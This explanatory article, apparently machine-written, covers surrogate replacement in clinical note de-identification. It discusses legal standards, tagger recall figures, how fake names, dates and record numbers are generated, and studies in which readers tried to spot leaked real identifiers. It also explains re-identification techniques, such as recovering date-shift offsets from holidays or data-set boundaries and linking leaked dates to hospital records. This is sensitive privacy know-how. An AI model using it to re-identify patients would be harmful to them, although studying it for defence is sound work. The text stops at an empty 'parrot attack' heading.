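# Surrogate Replacement in Clinical Text De-identification: Its Risks and Its Lessons for Generative Models

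## What de-identification removes from clinical notes and what it misses

De-identification means finding the details in a medical record that identify someone and removing or replacing them, so that people outside the patient's care can use the record. Hospitals need it because much of their information about patients is in free text, such as discharge summaries, nursing notes, and letters between doctors. Researchers want that text to study disease and train software. They normally need the patients' consent, an ethics board's approval, or both to read it with identifying details left in, but many jurisdictions waive those requirements for de-identified text.

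De-identification is meant to remove protected health information (PHI), which is health information linked to an identifiable person. In a clinical note, the identifiers are mainly names, dates, numbers and places. Software called a tagger first marks them in the text. The hospital can then redact each one, leaving a blank or a label such as [NAME], or use surrogate replacement, which substitutes a realistic invented value of the same type, such as a false name for a real one. Surrogates keep the note readable. They may also protect patients when the tagger misses a real name, because a reader can mistake the missed name for a surrogate. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight. Language models can now invent surrogates, train on text that contains them, or learn to output them where real personal data could have appeared.

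### One note, four versions

Take an invented note about an invented patient, and a tagger that makes one mistake.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Harold Quennell, 67, of Millbrook, admitted 3/14/2024 with chest pain. MRN 4471902. Hx Parkinson's. Seen by Dr. Osei. Rose to collect him 3/17, call 555-0142. |
| Tagged | ⟨NAME Harold Quennell⟩, 67, of ⟨PLACE Millbrook⟩, admitted ⟨DATE 3/14/2024⟩ with chest pain. MRN ⟨ID 4471902⟩. Hx Parkinson's. Seen by Dr. ⟨NAME Osei⟩. Rose to collect him ⟨DATE 3/17⟩, call ⟨PHONE 555-0142⟩. |
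| Redacted | [NAME], 67, of [PLACE], admitted [DATE] with chest pain. MRN [ID]. Hx Parkinson's. Seen by Dr. [NAME]. Rose to collect him [DATE], call [PHONE]. |
| With surrogates | Martin Albrecht, 67, of Fairhaven, admitted 5/2/2024 with chest pain. MRN 8830516. Hx Parkinson's. Seen by Dr. Lindqvist. Rose to collect him 5/5, call 555-0178. |

The tagger caught seven of the eight identifiers (MRN is the medical record number). It left the age alone because American rules treat ages as identifying only from 90 up, and it correctly left Parkinson's, a surname that here refers to a disease. It missed the name of the patient's daughter, Rose, which is also an ordinary English word and appears at the start of a sentence, where any word would be capitalized. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) describes a real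 language processor that took the name Rose to mean "increased".

In the redacted version, Rose is the only name left, so any reader can see that it is real. In the last version, readers cannot tell from the text that Rose is a real name and Martin Albrecht is a replacement. Both dates in that version are 49 days later than in the original, which preserves the three-day stay and the days of the week.

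### What the law counts as de-identified

The American rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two routes, Safe Harbor and expert determination. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes eighteen types of identifier, which *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) lists in full. They include names, places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, ages over 89, phone numbers, email addresses, and social security and medical record numbers. The last type covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

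Under expert determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information the recipient could reasonably get. The rule, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, does not set a numerical threshold for "very small".

Safe Harbor makes no allowance for a tagger's miss rate, so a note with one leaked surname still contains PHI under that standard. Expert determination leaves room to argue that a few leaks among many surrogates carry little risk, so the case for hiding in plain sight applies mostly to that route. Read strictly, Safe Harbor's list of identifiers does not cover clinicians' names, so Dr. Osei's name could have stayed in the note. Neamatullah and colleagues removed such names anyway, along with ward names and bare years, reasoning that a reader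 can learn from a phrase like "CABG 1996" when a patient had bypass surgery, which narrows down who the patient could be.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identified or identifiable individual (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*), and it gives no list of identifiers to remove. The regulation defines pseudonymised data as data that nobody can attribute to a person without additional information that the holder keeps separately, such as a table matching surrogates to patients. For a hospital that keeps such a table, the notes remain personal data and the regulation still applies. But in September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data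 for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A surname left in the notes would weaken a recipient's case for this, because the recipient could use it to identify the patient.

### From Scrub to the shared test sets

Sweeney (1996), in *Replacing Personally-Identifying Information in Medical Records, the Scrub System*, worked on 275 children's records that included 3,198 letters to referring doctors. The obvious method, searching the text for the name, address and phone number already on file, found no more than 30–60% of the identifiers, because doctors also wrote about relatives, used nicknames and added phone numbers that were not on file. Scrub instead ran many detectors in parallel, each for one type of identifier, such as first names, street addresses or dates, and used the most confident detector's result for each stretch of text. Sweeney reported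 that Scrub found 99–100% of the identifiers, although Meystre and colleagues point out that the paper does not explain how the correct answers were determined.

Scrub already used surrogates, with a lookup table that returned the same false name each time a given real name appeared. Sweeney also saw that a sequence of events can single out a patient even after every explicit identifier is removed, a limit that better detection would not overcome. One of the paper's examples is a man who developed Hodgkin's disease while serving as US ambassador to England.

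MIMIC, a large collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, uses redaction. Software by Neamatullah and colleagues replaced names and places with bracketed labels giving the type of identifier, and shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days. The notes in a later version, MIMIC-IV, have only underscores where identifiers were removed. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, had to infer from context what each blank had held before filling it with a surrogate.

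Developers of taggers needed notes with the identifiers still in place and a reliable answer key, which no hospital could publish. Neamatullah and colleagues instead marked the identifiers in 2,434 nursing notes by hand, using experts, replaced them with invented ones, called surrogates, and released the result. The i2b2 project (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) did the same for two public contests, with 889 discharge summaries in 2006 and 1,304 records from 296 patients in 2014. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, report that the 2006 organisers made some names deliberately difficult, such as "Bell Nexbeathefarst", and that the later sets used more realistic ones. So most published accuracy figures come from tests in which software looks for invented identifiers, and the choice of surrogates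 affects the score. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, no tool found more than 63% of the name words in the 2006 set, while the best found 94% in the 2014 set.

### Recall, precision and the chance of a leak

A tagger's recall is the share of true identifiers that it finds, and low recall exposes patients. Its precision is the share of the items it flags that really are identifiers. In the note about Harold Quennell, recall is 7/8, or 87.5%, and precision is 7/7. Low precision damages the data. If the tagger had also flagged Parkinson's, for example, precision would have dropped to 7/8 and a researcher would have lost a diagnosis.

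A recall of 99% sounds safe until one asks about whole documents. Suppose the tagger misses any given identifier with probability *e*. It catches that identifier with probability 1 − *e*. If the misses are independent of one another, it catches all *n* identifiers in a document with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, and so

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If a system misses 1% of identifiers (*e* = 1%) and a note contains 20 of them (*n* = 20), the chance that it removes them all is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The other 18% or so of notes would still contain at least one real identifier, so a hospital that releases 10,000 such notes should expect around 1,800 of them to leak one.

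Taggers violate the formula's assumption that misses are independent. A tagger that misses the name Rose on the first line of a note will probably miss it on the fifth. This clustering leaves the total number of leaks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer notes, so each leaking note exposes more on average. If every note leaked either everything or nothing, only 1% of the notes in the example would leak. If no note leaked more than once, 20% would. The formula's 18% is therefore near the top of the possible range, and the true figure is probably lower.

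A note's length affects its chance of a leak as much as the miss rate does, because longer notes tend to contain more identifiers. Burkin's test set has 29,023 identifiers in 494 discharge summaries, or about 59 each. At a 1% miss rate, the formula gives a summary with 59 identifiers a 45% chance of leaking at least one. The nursing notes in the same study average fewer than one identifier each. Burkin's most sensitive configuration missed 10 identifiers across 1,307 of these notes, so at least 99% of them had no missed identifiers.

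### How much current taggers miss

Burkin's November 2026 comparison includes two older tools that rely on dictionaries and rules, deid (Neamatullah and colleagues, 2008) and Philter. It also includes the Stanford/Penn tagger, which is a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. Burkin's own toolkit adds a language model that runs on a single graphics card inside the hospital.

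| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's toolkit, set for recall | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Burkin's toolkit, set for precision | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

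The scoring is lenient because it counts an identifier as found if a tool flags any part of it. Some of the gaps come from how Burkin built the discharge summaries. Many of MIMIC's blanks had no indication of their type, and Burkin filled them with names. Stanford/Penn found only 41% of those names but more than 99% of everything else. The deid figure for nursing notes is biased in the other direction because deid's developers tuned it on those notes.

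Burkin also cites a much starker result from Moore and colleagues, who ran a transformer trained on the 2014 i2b2 records on the nursing notes. It found 39% of the words in people's names, while two dictionary tools found 97%. Moore and colleagues suspect that layout explains the transformer's low score, because most names in the i2b2 records appear at the top of the page near the record number, while names in nursing notes can appear anywhere. But the test had only 228 name words, and both dictionary tools were working on familiar material. One was deid, and the other's developers had built it on notes from the same Boston hospital.

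The 39% figure is not typical of transformers trained on i2b2. Kuo and colleagues tested another one on 3,650 British radiology and pathology records with their real identifiers, and it found 98% of the names, nearly all of which were clinicians'. Moore and colleagues tested six tools on real radiology reports from a Toronto children's hospital. The transformer found 14% of name words, and the best tool found 57%. Results vary so widely that a hospital can't learn much from a published recall figure about how well a tool will work on its own notes.

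Running two tools together can find more identifiers. When Moore and colleagues combined the flags from the transformer and one of the dictionary tools, recall across all identifier types in the nursing notes reached 98%, but their scores imply that fewer than one flag in five was correct. Asking a model to check its own work can lose identifiers. When Burkin had the language model review its list of findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

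De-identification also misses more identifiers for some patients than for others. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained a version of BERT, a small language model, on 1,000 MIMIC summaries filled with American-style surrogates. It found 99% of identifiers of that style. When they swapped in names, addresses and phone numbers in Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali styles, recall fell to between 75% and 83%. At a 20% miss rate, the leak formula gives a note with 20 identifiers a 99% chance of exposing at least one. More varied training data closed most of the gap. A version trained on the other styles but not the Bengali one still found 99.5% of the Bengali-style identifiers.

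### Identifiers missing from the answer key

All these percentages depend on people having marked the identifiers correctly, and people miss some too. Neamatullah and colleagues had three clinicians mark the nursing notes separately. A single clinician found 81% of the identifiers on average, and the weakest found 63%. Combining two clinicians' marks raised this to 94%, and combining three raised it to 98%. Kuo and colleagues had pairs of clinicians mark the same records, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked a word. When they looked again, they always agreed on whether it was an identifier.

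*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight large language models with older tools on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 96% recall. Of the 211 identifiers it missed, 61 were local terms, mostly building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital. Naming those categories in the prompt reduced the 61 misses to 13.

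The models also flagged 414 items that were not in the answer key, and the scoring counted each one as an error. Palacios and colleagues picked the ten notes where the models' output differed most from the key and asked an expert to judge 49 of the disputed items. All 49 were PHI. They comprised 22 distinct terms, including operating room codes, and marking every occurrence of these terms added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already marked in the ten notes. On these notes, the recall of Sonnet with its standard instructions fell from 97.2% against the old key to 84.7% against the new one.

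That drop comes from the ten worst notes, which the team chose deliberately, so it is not an estimate for the whole collection. The corrected key also favours the models, because it could include only terms that a model had flagged and still omits anything that both the models and the annotators missed. The leak is arguably minor, too. "TCH" counts as PHI under the catch-all at the end of the Safe Harbor list, but thousands of patients share it, and leaking it harms a family much less than leaking a surname. Still, recall looked excellent because the annotators and the taggers had missed the same terms, and missed surnames can stay hidden in the same way.

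A hospital can retrain a tagger only on the misses that its reviewers notice. A name that both the tagger and the reviewers miss is released with the notes, and redaction leaves it as the only real name on a page of labels. Surrogates were an attempt to protect that patient without anyone having to find the name.

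## How surrogates are generated and kept consistent

A missed name can pass for a surrogate only if the surrogates around it look like real names. Surrogates also have to be consistent with one another and with the surrounding text. Software can generate a phone number from random digits, but a name has to match the pronouns used for the person and stay the same throughout the record, and a date has to fit the other dates. Surrogate generators therefore use a different rule for each type of identifier.

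*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) sets out a recent version of these rules. SHIELD is a public test set of 1,381 Stanford notes, released in May 2026, with real clinical text and invented identifiers. The examples below reuse Harold Quennell's note.

| Identifier | SHIELD's rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names of patients and doctors | A credible name in the same form | Harold Quennell → Martin Albrecht |
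| Dates | One shift of 3 to 90 days for each patient | 3/14/2024 → 5/2/2024 |
| Record and ID numbers | Format-preserving encryption | 4471902 → 8830516 |
| Phone numbers and places | A random, credible value in the same format | 555-0142 → 555-0178 |
| Ages | No change up to 89; higher ages become 89 | 67 → 67 |

Stanford applies similar rules on a much larger scale in its research repository, which opened in 2019 and holds records on more than 3.4 million patients. In *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Callahan, Ashley and colleagues (2023) report that Stanford's tagger, TiDE, marks the identifiers. Other software then replaces the names, picks new addresses at random and shifts all of a patient's dates by one random amount. Stanford still classifies the result as high-risk data. Researchers must use it on a secure platform and sign an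 agreement not to re-identify anyone.

### Names and places

Most generators take names from lists. Neamatullah and colleagues used public lists and randomly swapped the first and last names. *Comparing Rule-based, Feature-based and Deep Neural Methods for De-identification* (2020) describes a Dutch test set whose surrogate names came from the 10,000 most common family and given names.

*Generation of Surrogates for De-Identification of Electronic Health Records* (Chen, Jonnagaddala and colleagues, 2019) describes software that tries to match each surrogate first name to the patient's sex. It looks up the real name in a male list and a female list, then picks a surrogate from the list where it found the name. If the name is in both lists or neither, the software assigns a sex at random. A man called Robin may therefore become Susan in a note that still calls him "he". The same mismatch can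 happen to anyone whose name is too unusual to be in the lists.

Matching for ethnicity is less common. Stanford's system matched names for sex but not ethnicity when Callahan and colleagues described it. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* mentions a tool from the company nference that adjusts for both. Without ethnicity matching, a patient who needs a Vietnamese interpreter could be given the name Martin Albrecht, but a matched surrogate reveals something about the real name.

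Yogarajan, Pfahringer and Mayo (2019), in *Automatic end-to-end De-identification*, point out that a rare name looks false if it appears too often, and describe tables for replacing each name with one of similar frequency.

Initials need their own rule because the software may not be able to tell whether "JS" in a note means John Smith or Jack Scott. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by moving every initial in a document the same number of letters along the alphabet, with the number changing from document to document. With a shift of two, J becomes L and S becomes U, so John Smith might become Luke Underwood, and "JS" becomes "LU" whichever person it refers to.

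Chen and colleagues took the letter shift from Stubbs, Uzuner and their team, who made the 2014 i2b2 test set. According to *De-Identification of French Unstructured Clinical Notes for Machine Learning Tasks* (2022), that team chose replacement places at random from lists sorted by type of location and moved all the dates by the same random number of days. Yogarajan and colleagues reviewed four accounts of how surrogates are made, two of them from the i2b2 organisers, and list dates, ages, email addresses, places and professions as types that needed a manual check afterwards. The i2b2 surrogates therefore relied partly on manual work, which would be impractical for a hospital with millions of notes.

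Surrogate place names can be new or taken from the data itself. Neamatullah and colleagues substituted small towns from a different part of the country. In the Dutch set, the hospital names already in the data were shuffled, so real hospitals still appear, but in the wrong notes.

### Record numbers, phone numbers and emails

For numbers and addresses that carry no medical meaning, a random string in the original format is usually enough. But a reader could recognize some surrogates as fake. Chen and colleagues give every email address 32 random characters before "@gmail.com", and their phone numbers have nine digits, while real Australian ones have ten. A real address that the tagger missed would stand out beside these surrogates. This hardly mattered in their 2,100 pathology reports, which contained only seven contact details.

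Random record numbers have two other drawbacks. The software has to store a table so that each original number always gets the same surrogate, and it has to check for duplicates. If it drew seven-digit numbers independently for 10,000 patients, about five pairs of patients would share a number.

Format-preserving encryption avoids both problems. It turns 4471902 into another seven-digit number, whereas ordinary encryption would turn it into a string of arbitrary characters. Under a given secret key, each seven-digit number has exactly one surrogate, and no two numbers share one. The software needs no table, and anyone who holds the key can recover the original.

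The usual designs work in rounds. The first round splits a record number such as 4471902 into 447 and 1902. A function that depends on the secret key turns 1902 into a three-digit number, such as 816. Adding 816 to 447 gives 1263, and keeping only the last three digits leaves 263. The two parts then swap roles, and the next round uses 263 to scramble 1902. After several rounds, the result bears no visible relation to the original. Each round is reversible because someone with the key can compute 816 again from 1902 and subtract it. The weakness is that anyone who steals the key can recover every record number.

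### Dates and ages

Most systems shift dates by one secret offset per patient. Stanford's repository stores each offset in a codebook that only a few staff can open. For SHIELD, Posada and colleagues instead calculate the offset from the patient's identifier and a secret key. They use the output of a standard function, HMAC-SHA256, to set a shift between 3 and 90 days, so the same patient always gets the same shift.

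Take an invented patient with three clinic visits and an offset of 40 days.

| Visit | Original date | Shifted date |
|---|---|---|
| 1: influenza | Monday, December 9, 2024 | Saturday, January 18, 2025 |
| 2: follow-up | Friday, December 27, 2024 | Wednesday, February 5, 2025 |
| 3: follow-up | Monday, February 3, 2025 | Saturday, March 15, 2025 |

The gaps between visits are still 18 and 38 days, because the offset *k* cancels out:

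(*d*₂ + *k*) − (*d*₁ + *k*) = *d*₂ − *d*₁.

The shift puts two of the visits on a Saturday, when the clinic may be closed. It also disrupts references to holidays. If the first note asks the patient to return "the Friday after Christmas", the shifted version implies a wait of eleven months. Peter Szolovits, one of the i2b2 team, gave a similar example in the 2019 mailing-list thread *Synthetic replacement feature in cTAKES Scrubber*: a patient admitted in mid-December and due home right after Christmas seems to face a very long stay once the admission moves to January.

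A short date shift is more likely than a long one to preserve the season. Shifting this patient's dates by forty days leaves the influenza in winter, but Chen and colleagues allow shifts of up to 730 days, which could move it to July.

Whether a stated age still matches the shifted dates can depend on whether the birth date is shifted too. Suppose this patient was born on January 20, 1965, and the second note gives his age as 59. If his birth date also moves by 40 days, to March 1, he is still 59 at the shifted visit. If his birth date is unchanged, he has already turned 60 and the note contradicts itself. Chen and colleagues introduce a contradiction by adding the offset to ages as well as dates. After a two-year shift, their rule would change a 67-year-old's age to 69, although his shifted birth and visit dates would still put him at 67. SHIELD leaves most ages unchanged but caps them at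 89. A 94-year-old is therefore listed as 89, but a reader could still work out an age of about 94 from a birth date elsewhere in the note, because SHIELD moves it by at most 90 days.

Shifting dates by whole weeks preserves weekdays but leaves an attacker fewer offsets to try. There are 88 whole-day offsets between 3 and 90, but only 12 are multiples of seven. An older version of MIMIC had more possible offsets because it moved dates by years. According to PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, those shifts preserved both the day of the week and the season.

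*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) recommends shifting vague dates, such as a month or a season, as a range, so that the result does not seem more precise than the original. With a 49-day offset, "March 2024" becomes April 19 to May 19.

A single true date can undo the shift for a patient's whole record. Chen and colleagues warn that holiday names left in the text can reveal such a date. In the example, a note dated February 5 that mentions "two days after Christmas" reveals the 40-day shift.

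*Truncate and Shift* (2021) explains that a data set's start and end dates can also reveal offsets. Suppose the real records end on June 30, 2024, and each patient's dates move forward by 1 to 365 days. A patient whose last visit is now dated June 25, 2025 must have an offset of at least 360 days. Cutting off both ends of the shifted data set removes these records, along with some real data.

The French paper takes a different route and adds random noise to dates under local differential privacy, a formal limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. For any two possible true dates *v*₁ and *v*₂, and any published date *y*, a method *A* must satisfy

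Pr[*A*(*v*₁) = *y*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*v*₂) = *y*].

A smaller ε makes the true date harder to infer from the published one. The noise is typically about Δ/ε, where Δ is the width of the range of possible dates, so a range of 100 days and an ε of 2 give noise of about 50 days. If each date gets its own noise at that setting, two visits 18 days apart would swap order about 41% of the time. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same offset does not provide the privacy guarantee that ε measures, but it preserves their order.

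### Linking the mentions of one person

A lookup table like Scrub's keeps a person's surrogate consistent only if the name is always spelled the same way, but doctors write "Jon Smith" in one line and "J Smith" in the next. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows a note in which software replaced "Jon Smith" with "Morgan Blake" and "J Smith" with "B Cooper", so one doctor appeared as two people. Das and colleagues call this identity fragmentation, or splitting. The opposite failure is merging, where two people receive the same surrogate and the record falsely connects them.

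A looser rule for matching names splits fewer people but merges more. The French paper uses a strict rule. Its software looks up the full name in a table, then the surname alone. If it finds only the surname, it reuses that surname's surrogate and generates a new first name, so Jon and Mary Smith still share a surname. But "J Smith" is not an exact match for "Jon Smith", so the rule as described would give the doctor's abbreviated name a new first name, as if it belonged to a relative.

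Chen and colleagues use a looser rule. They reduce each name to a key made of the first two letters of each part, so John Smith becomes JOSM and J Smith becomes J-SM, with a hyphen for the missing letter. They treat two names as the same person if more than half of the four positions match. The rule links J Smith to John Smith, because three positions match, and separates John Smith from Jack Scott, because only two do. It also merges relatives with similar names. Joan Smith has the same key as John Smith, and Jack Smith's key differs by one letter, so a wife or brother in the family history can receive the same surrogate name as the patient.

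Rules based on spelling alone fail on nicknames. In Szolovits's example, Joseph P. Smith becomes Robert J. Quincy, so "Joe" has to become "Bob". Szolovits also argues that the tagger and the surrogate generator should work closely together. If the tagger first replaces every name with [person], the information about which labels referred to the same person is lost.

Even identically spelled names can belong to different patients. Yogarajan and colleagues imagine two patients of similar age called Anne Smith, one with cancer and one with heart disease. To keep them apart across many documents, the software needs other details about each woman, and keeping those details throughout the process raises the risk of re-identification. Some researchers deliberately vary a person's surrogate from one mention to the next to make leaks harder to find.

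### G-RELIC's test of consistency

Das and colleagues, who work at Oracle Health AI, built G-RELIC to keep surrogates consistent across a patient's whole history. It stores people and their details in a graph, a network of linked records. When a new mention arrives, the software first looks for an exact match on something like a medical record number. If it finds none, it collects people of the same sex with similar names and scores each one on the details that both records contain:

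*R* = Σ *wᵢSᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

*Sᵢ* is the similarity of one detail, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is its weight. Suppose "J Smith" and "Jon Smith" match fully on surname (weight 3) and city (weight 1), and score 0.7 on first name (weight 2). Then *R* = (3 + 1 + 1.4)/6 = 0.9. If the best score reaches a threshold and the match passes a further check, the new mention takes that person's surrogate. If the match fails the check, the software logs it for staff to review. If no score reaches the threshold, the software creates a new person. Das and colleagues report that the software can still split one person into two when record numbers are missing and the other details are sparse.

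G-RELIC picks a date offset for each patient, then uses rules and a language model to check that the shifted history is medically plausible, for example that influenza still falls in winter.

Das and colleagues tested their own system on 400 documents covering 50 patients. Half were real production records, and the rest were notes written by clinicians or curated by staff. They mainly compared the system with an earlier method that combines rules with prompts to a language model.

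| Share handled consistently | Prompt-based method | G-RELIC |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, overall ("relational integrity") | 62.1% | 92.5% |
| Names of people only | 62.4% | 91.2% |
| Dates and times, overall ("temporal coherence") | 46.0% | 91.9% |
| Order of events | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| Intervals | 20.9% | 97.8% |
| Date format and weekday | 60.0% | 98.2% |
| Medical plausibility | 63.2% | 88.1% |

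The first score is the share of 1,250 mentions that received the same surrogate throughout a document. It detects when one person is given several surrogates but not when several people are given the same one, so software that gave everyone the same name would score 100%. Two-fifths of the mentions were ages, birth dates or marital statuses, but the score for people's names alone is about the same.

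The temporal score is the share of 785 instances that passed one of the four checks. The four results for G-RELIC average 91.5%, slightly below the 91.9% that Das and colleagues report. A bigger problem is that they compared G-RELIC with a weak "random shift" method, which preserved only 11.8% of intervals. Shifting a patient's dates by a single offset preserves every interval between the shifted dates, so their version presumably shifted each date separately. Much of G-RELIC's lead on intervals may therefore come from using one offset per patient, as hospitals did long before language models, and the test does not show how much the graph and the plausibility checks add.

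Oracle then ran G-RELIC on live records for a week, and it completed 98.7% of about 1.18 million requests. Privacy rules barred staff from reading the charts, so nobody checked whether the surrogates in them were consistent.

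## How well surrogates hide the identifiers that were missed

The argument for hiding in plain sight assumes that taggers miss some identifiers, that surrogates greatly outnumber the missed ones, and that a reader cannot tell the two apart. Callahan and colleagues explain that Stanford's research repository relies on this argument for the names its tagger misses.

The recall figures for current taggers support the first premise. The second depends on how good the tagger is. At 96% recall, a text with 1,000 identifiers ends up with 960 surrogates and 40 leaks, so an identifier picked at random has a 4% chance of being real. In the Toronto radiology reports, where the best tool found 57% of name words, a name would have about a 43% chance of being real. With the transformer that found only 14%, surrogates would give little protection, because an attacker could assume that every name was real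 and usually be right.

Most of the experiments test the third premise.

### Effective recall and the 2013 pilot

Let *R* be the tagger's recall and *h* the share of leaks that an attacker fails to find. Two groups of identifiers are then safe from that attacker: those that the hospital replaced, and those that leaked but stayed hidden. Together they make up the effective recall:

effective recall = *R* + (1 − *R*)*h*.

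After redaction, leaks stand out, so *h* is close to zero and effective recall is close to *R*. If every leak stayed hidden, *h* would be 1 and effective recall would be 100%, however many identifiers the tagger missed.

Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, tested the idea in a small pilot. Two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist read 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes that an automated system had de-identified. The results suggested that surrogates can conceal about 90% of leaks (*h* = 0.9). At that rate, a tagger with 94% recall has an effective recall of 99.4%, and one with 98% recall reaches 99.8%. Carrell and colleagues projected that surrogates could raise the effective recall of existing taggers above 99% without better detection. They limited the 90% estimate to text with an average or high density of identifiers and called for larger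 tests against a wider range of attackers.

### What hostile readers found

Carrell's group ran a tougher test in 2020. They used 4,000 documents from two healthcare settings to produce two sets of 100 documents in which surrogates replaced the identifiers a typical tagger had found. Four readers, two from the institution where the notes were written and two from outside it, then tried aggressively to find the identifiers the tagger had missed.

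| | Share of leaks found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All leaks | 26.8% | 37.2% |
| Patient names | 23% | 57% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Organization names | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Ages | 9% | 37% |
| Insiders, all types | 32% | 40% |
| Outsiders, all types | 22% | 33% |

The readers found more than twice the share of leaks that the pilot had suggested, which puts *h* at about 0.73. Ages were the hardest to spot, probably because one plausible age looks much like another, and organization names were the easiest. Insiders did better at spotting leaks than outsiders, perhaps because they knew the local clinics and doctors.

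The precision figures count against the third premise. If readers could not tell leaks from surrogates, 37% of the identifiers they flagged would be leaks only if 37% of all the identifiers were leaks, which would be a very poor result for a typical tagger. If 4% were leaks instead, the readers would have flagged 27% of the leaks but only about 2% of the surrogates, so they could partly tell the two apart. They still raised about five false alarms for every three leaks they found.

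A Dutch test published as a preprint in August 2026 was more reassuring. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, built a tagger that found 98.5% of the identifiers in reports from the two hospitals that supplied its training data. They gave 100 reports with surrogates to five native Dutch speakers (three clinical researchers and two radiology residents). The reports contained 21 leaks among 1,039 surrogates. Individual readers found between zero and three leaks, and together they found five: part of a surname, a fragment of an age, a hospital abbreviation, and a first name that appeared twice.

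The readers made 185 flags in total, and only six touched a leak. Several of them marked surrogate surnames as definite leaks while overlooking real identifiers. Builtjes and colleagues compared this with the precision of someone who can spot everything that looks like an identifier but cannot tell which ones are real. With *L* leaks and *S* surrogates, that precision is

*L* / (*L* + *S*) = 21 / (21 + 1,039) ≈ 2.0%.

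About 3% of the readers' flags were correct, and in a simulation of random flagging, no reader did significantly better than chance.

However, the test included only 21 leaks, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot them. The best reader detected 14% of them (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%), which is compatible with the 27% from 2020. The scoring also depended on one author's judgment. The tagger had missed something in 50 of the reports, but before the test this author reclassified 32 of them as effectively de-identified because the remaining fragments, such as a date reduced to a single digit, were undetectable. Those reports stayed in the test, and flagging one of the fragments would have counted as a false alarm.

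### The attacker's knowledge

An experiment in France shows how much the surrogates' ability to hide missed identifiers depends on who is looking. Grouin, Griffon and Névéol (2015), in *Is it possible to recover personal health information*, took 60 documents from a hospital in Rouen, many of them chosen because they contained text the researchers' own tagger was likely to fail on, such as hyphenated names. About 10% of the identifiers in the processed text were real. Six people spent roughly two hours each trying to mark the real ones.

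| Attacker | Share of leaks found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 50% | 62% |
| Developer 2 | 46% | 23% |
| Clinician at the hospital | 20% | 61% |
| Outside researcher 1 | 15% | 54% |
| Outside researcher 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Outside researcher 3 | 0% | 0% |

The two developers knew which kinds of identifier the software tended to miss. The 50% for the first developer looks too high, because their results on the four parts of the collection imply about 43% overall. Either way, both developers found far more than anyone else. Two of the outsiders did worse than random flagging, which would have been right about 10% of the time.

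In one document, the tagger missed that a patient had two children in Marseille and one in Corsica. Both developers recognized these places as real, and one outsider spotted Corsica. But the first developer also flagged the phone number of the patient's husband, which was in fact a surrogate, because the tagger often missed contact details in the body of a document.

The French figures also show that surrogates have to outnumber leaks within each type of identifier to hide them. The tagger caught every phone number and about 97% of surnames, but 35 of the 39 sets of initials in the final text were real. An attacker who realized this could have flagged every set of initials as real and been right about nine times out of ten.

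Grouin and colleagues also varied where the surrogate towns and hospitals came from. In half the documents, they came from the same French department as the real ones, and in the other half from a different department. Leaks were generally easier to find when the surrogates came from elsewhere. In documents about assorted patients, for example, the clinician found 34% of the leaks with distant surrogates and 18% with local ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because each of the four parts contained just 15 documents. A leaked Rouen suburb presumably stands out among towns from another region. Neamatullah and colleagues' choice of distant surrogate towns has this drawback. But with local surrogates, the software can pick the true place by chance. In a few cases it replaced a town with the same town spelled differently, such as "Bois-Guillaume" for "BOISGUILLAUME".

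An attacker who finds a leak must still identify the patient, and most leaked dates and doctors' names do not point to anyone on their own. The French attackers identified no patients through web searches and a reverse phone directory, although one outsider worked out which hospital the documents came from. Only the clinician, who had access to the hospital's record system, succeeded. For two patients with 15 documents each, the clinician combined the approximate date of a stay with diagnosis codes and retrieved their records, in 20 minutes for one and 30 for the other. The same approach failed for patients with a single document. Grouin and colleagues say the approach worked only because some real dates had leaked.

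### The parrot attack

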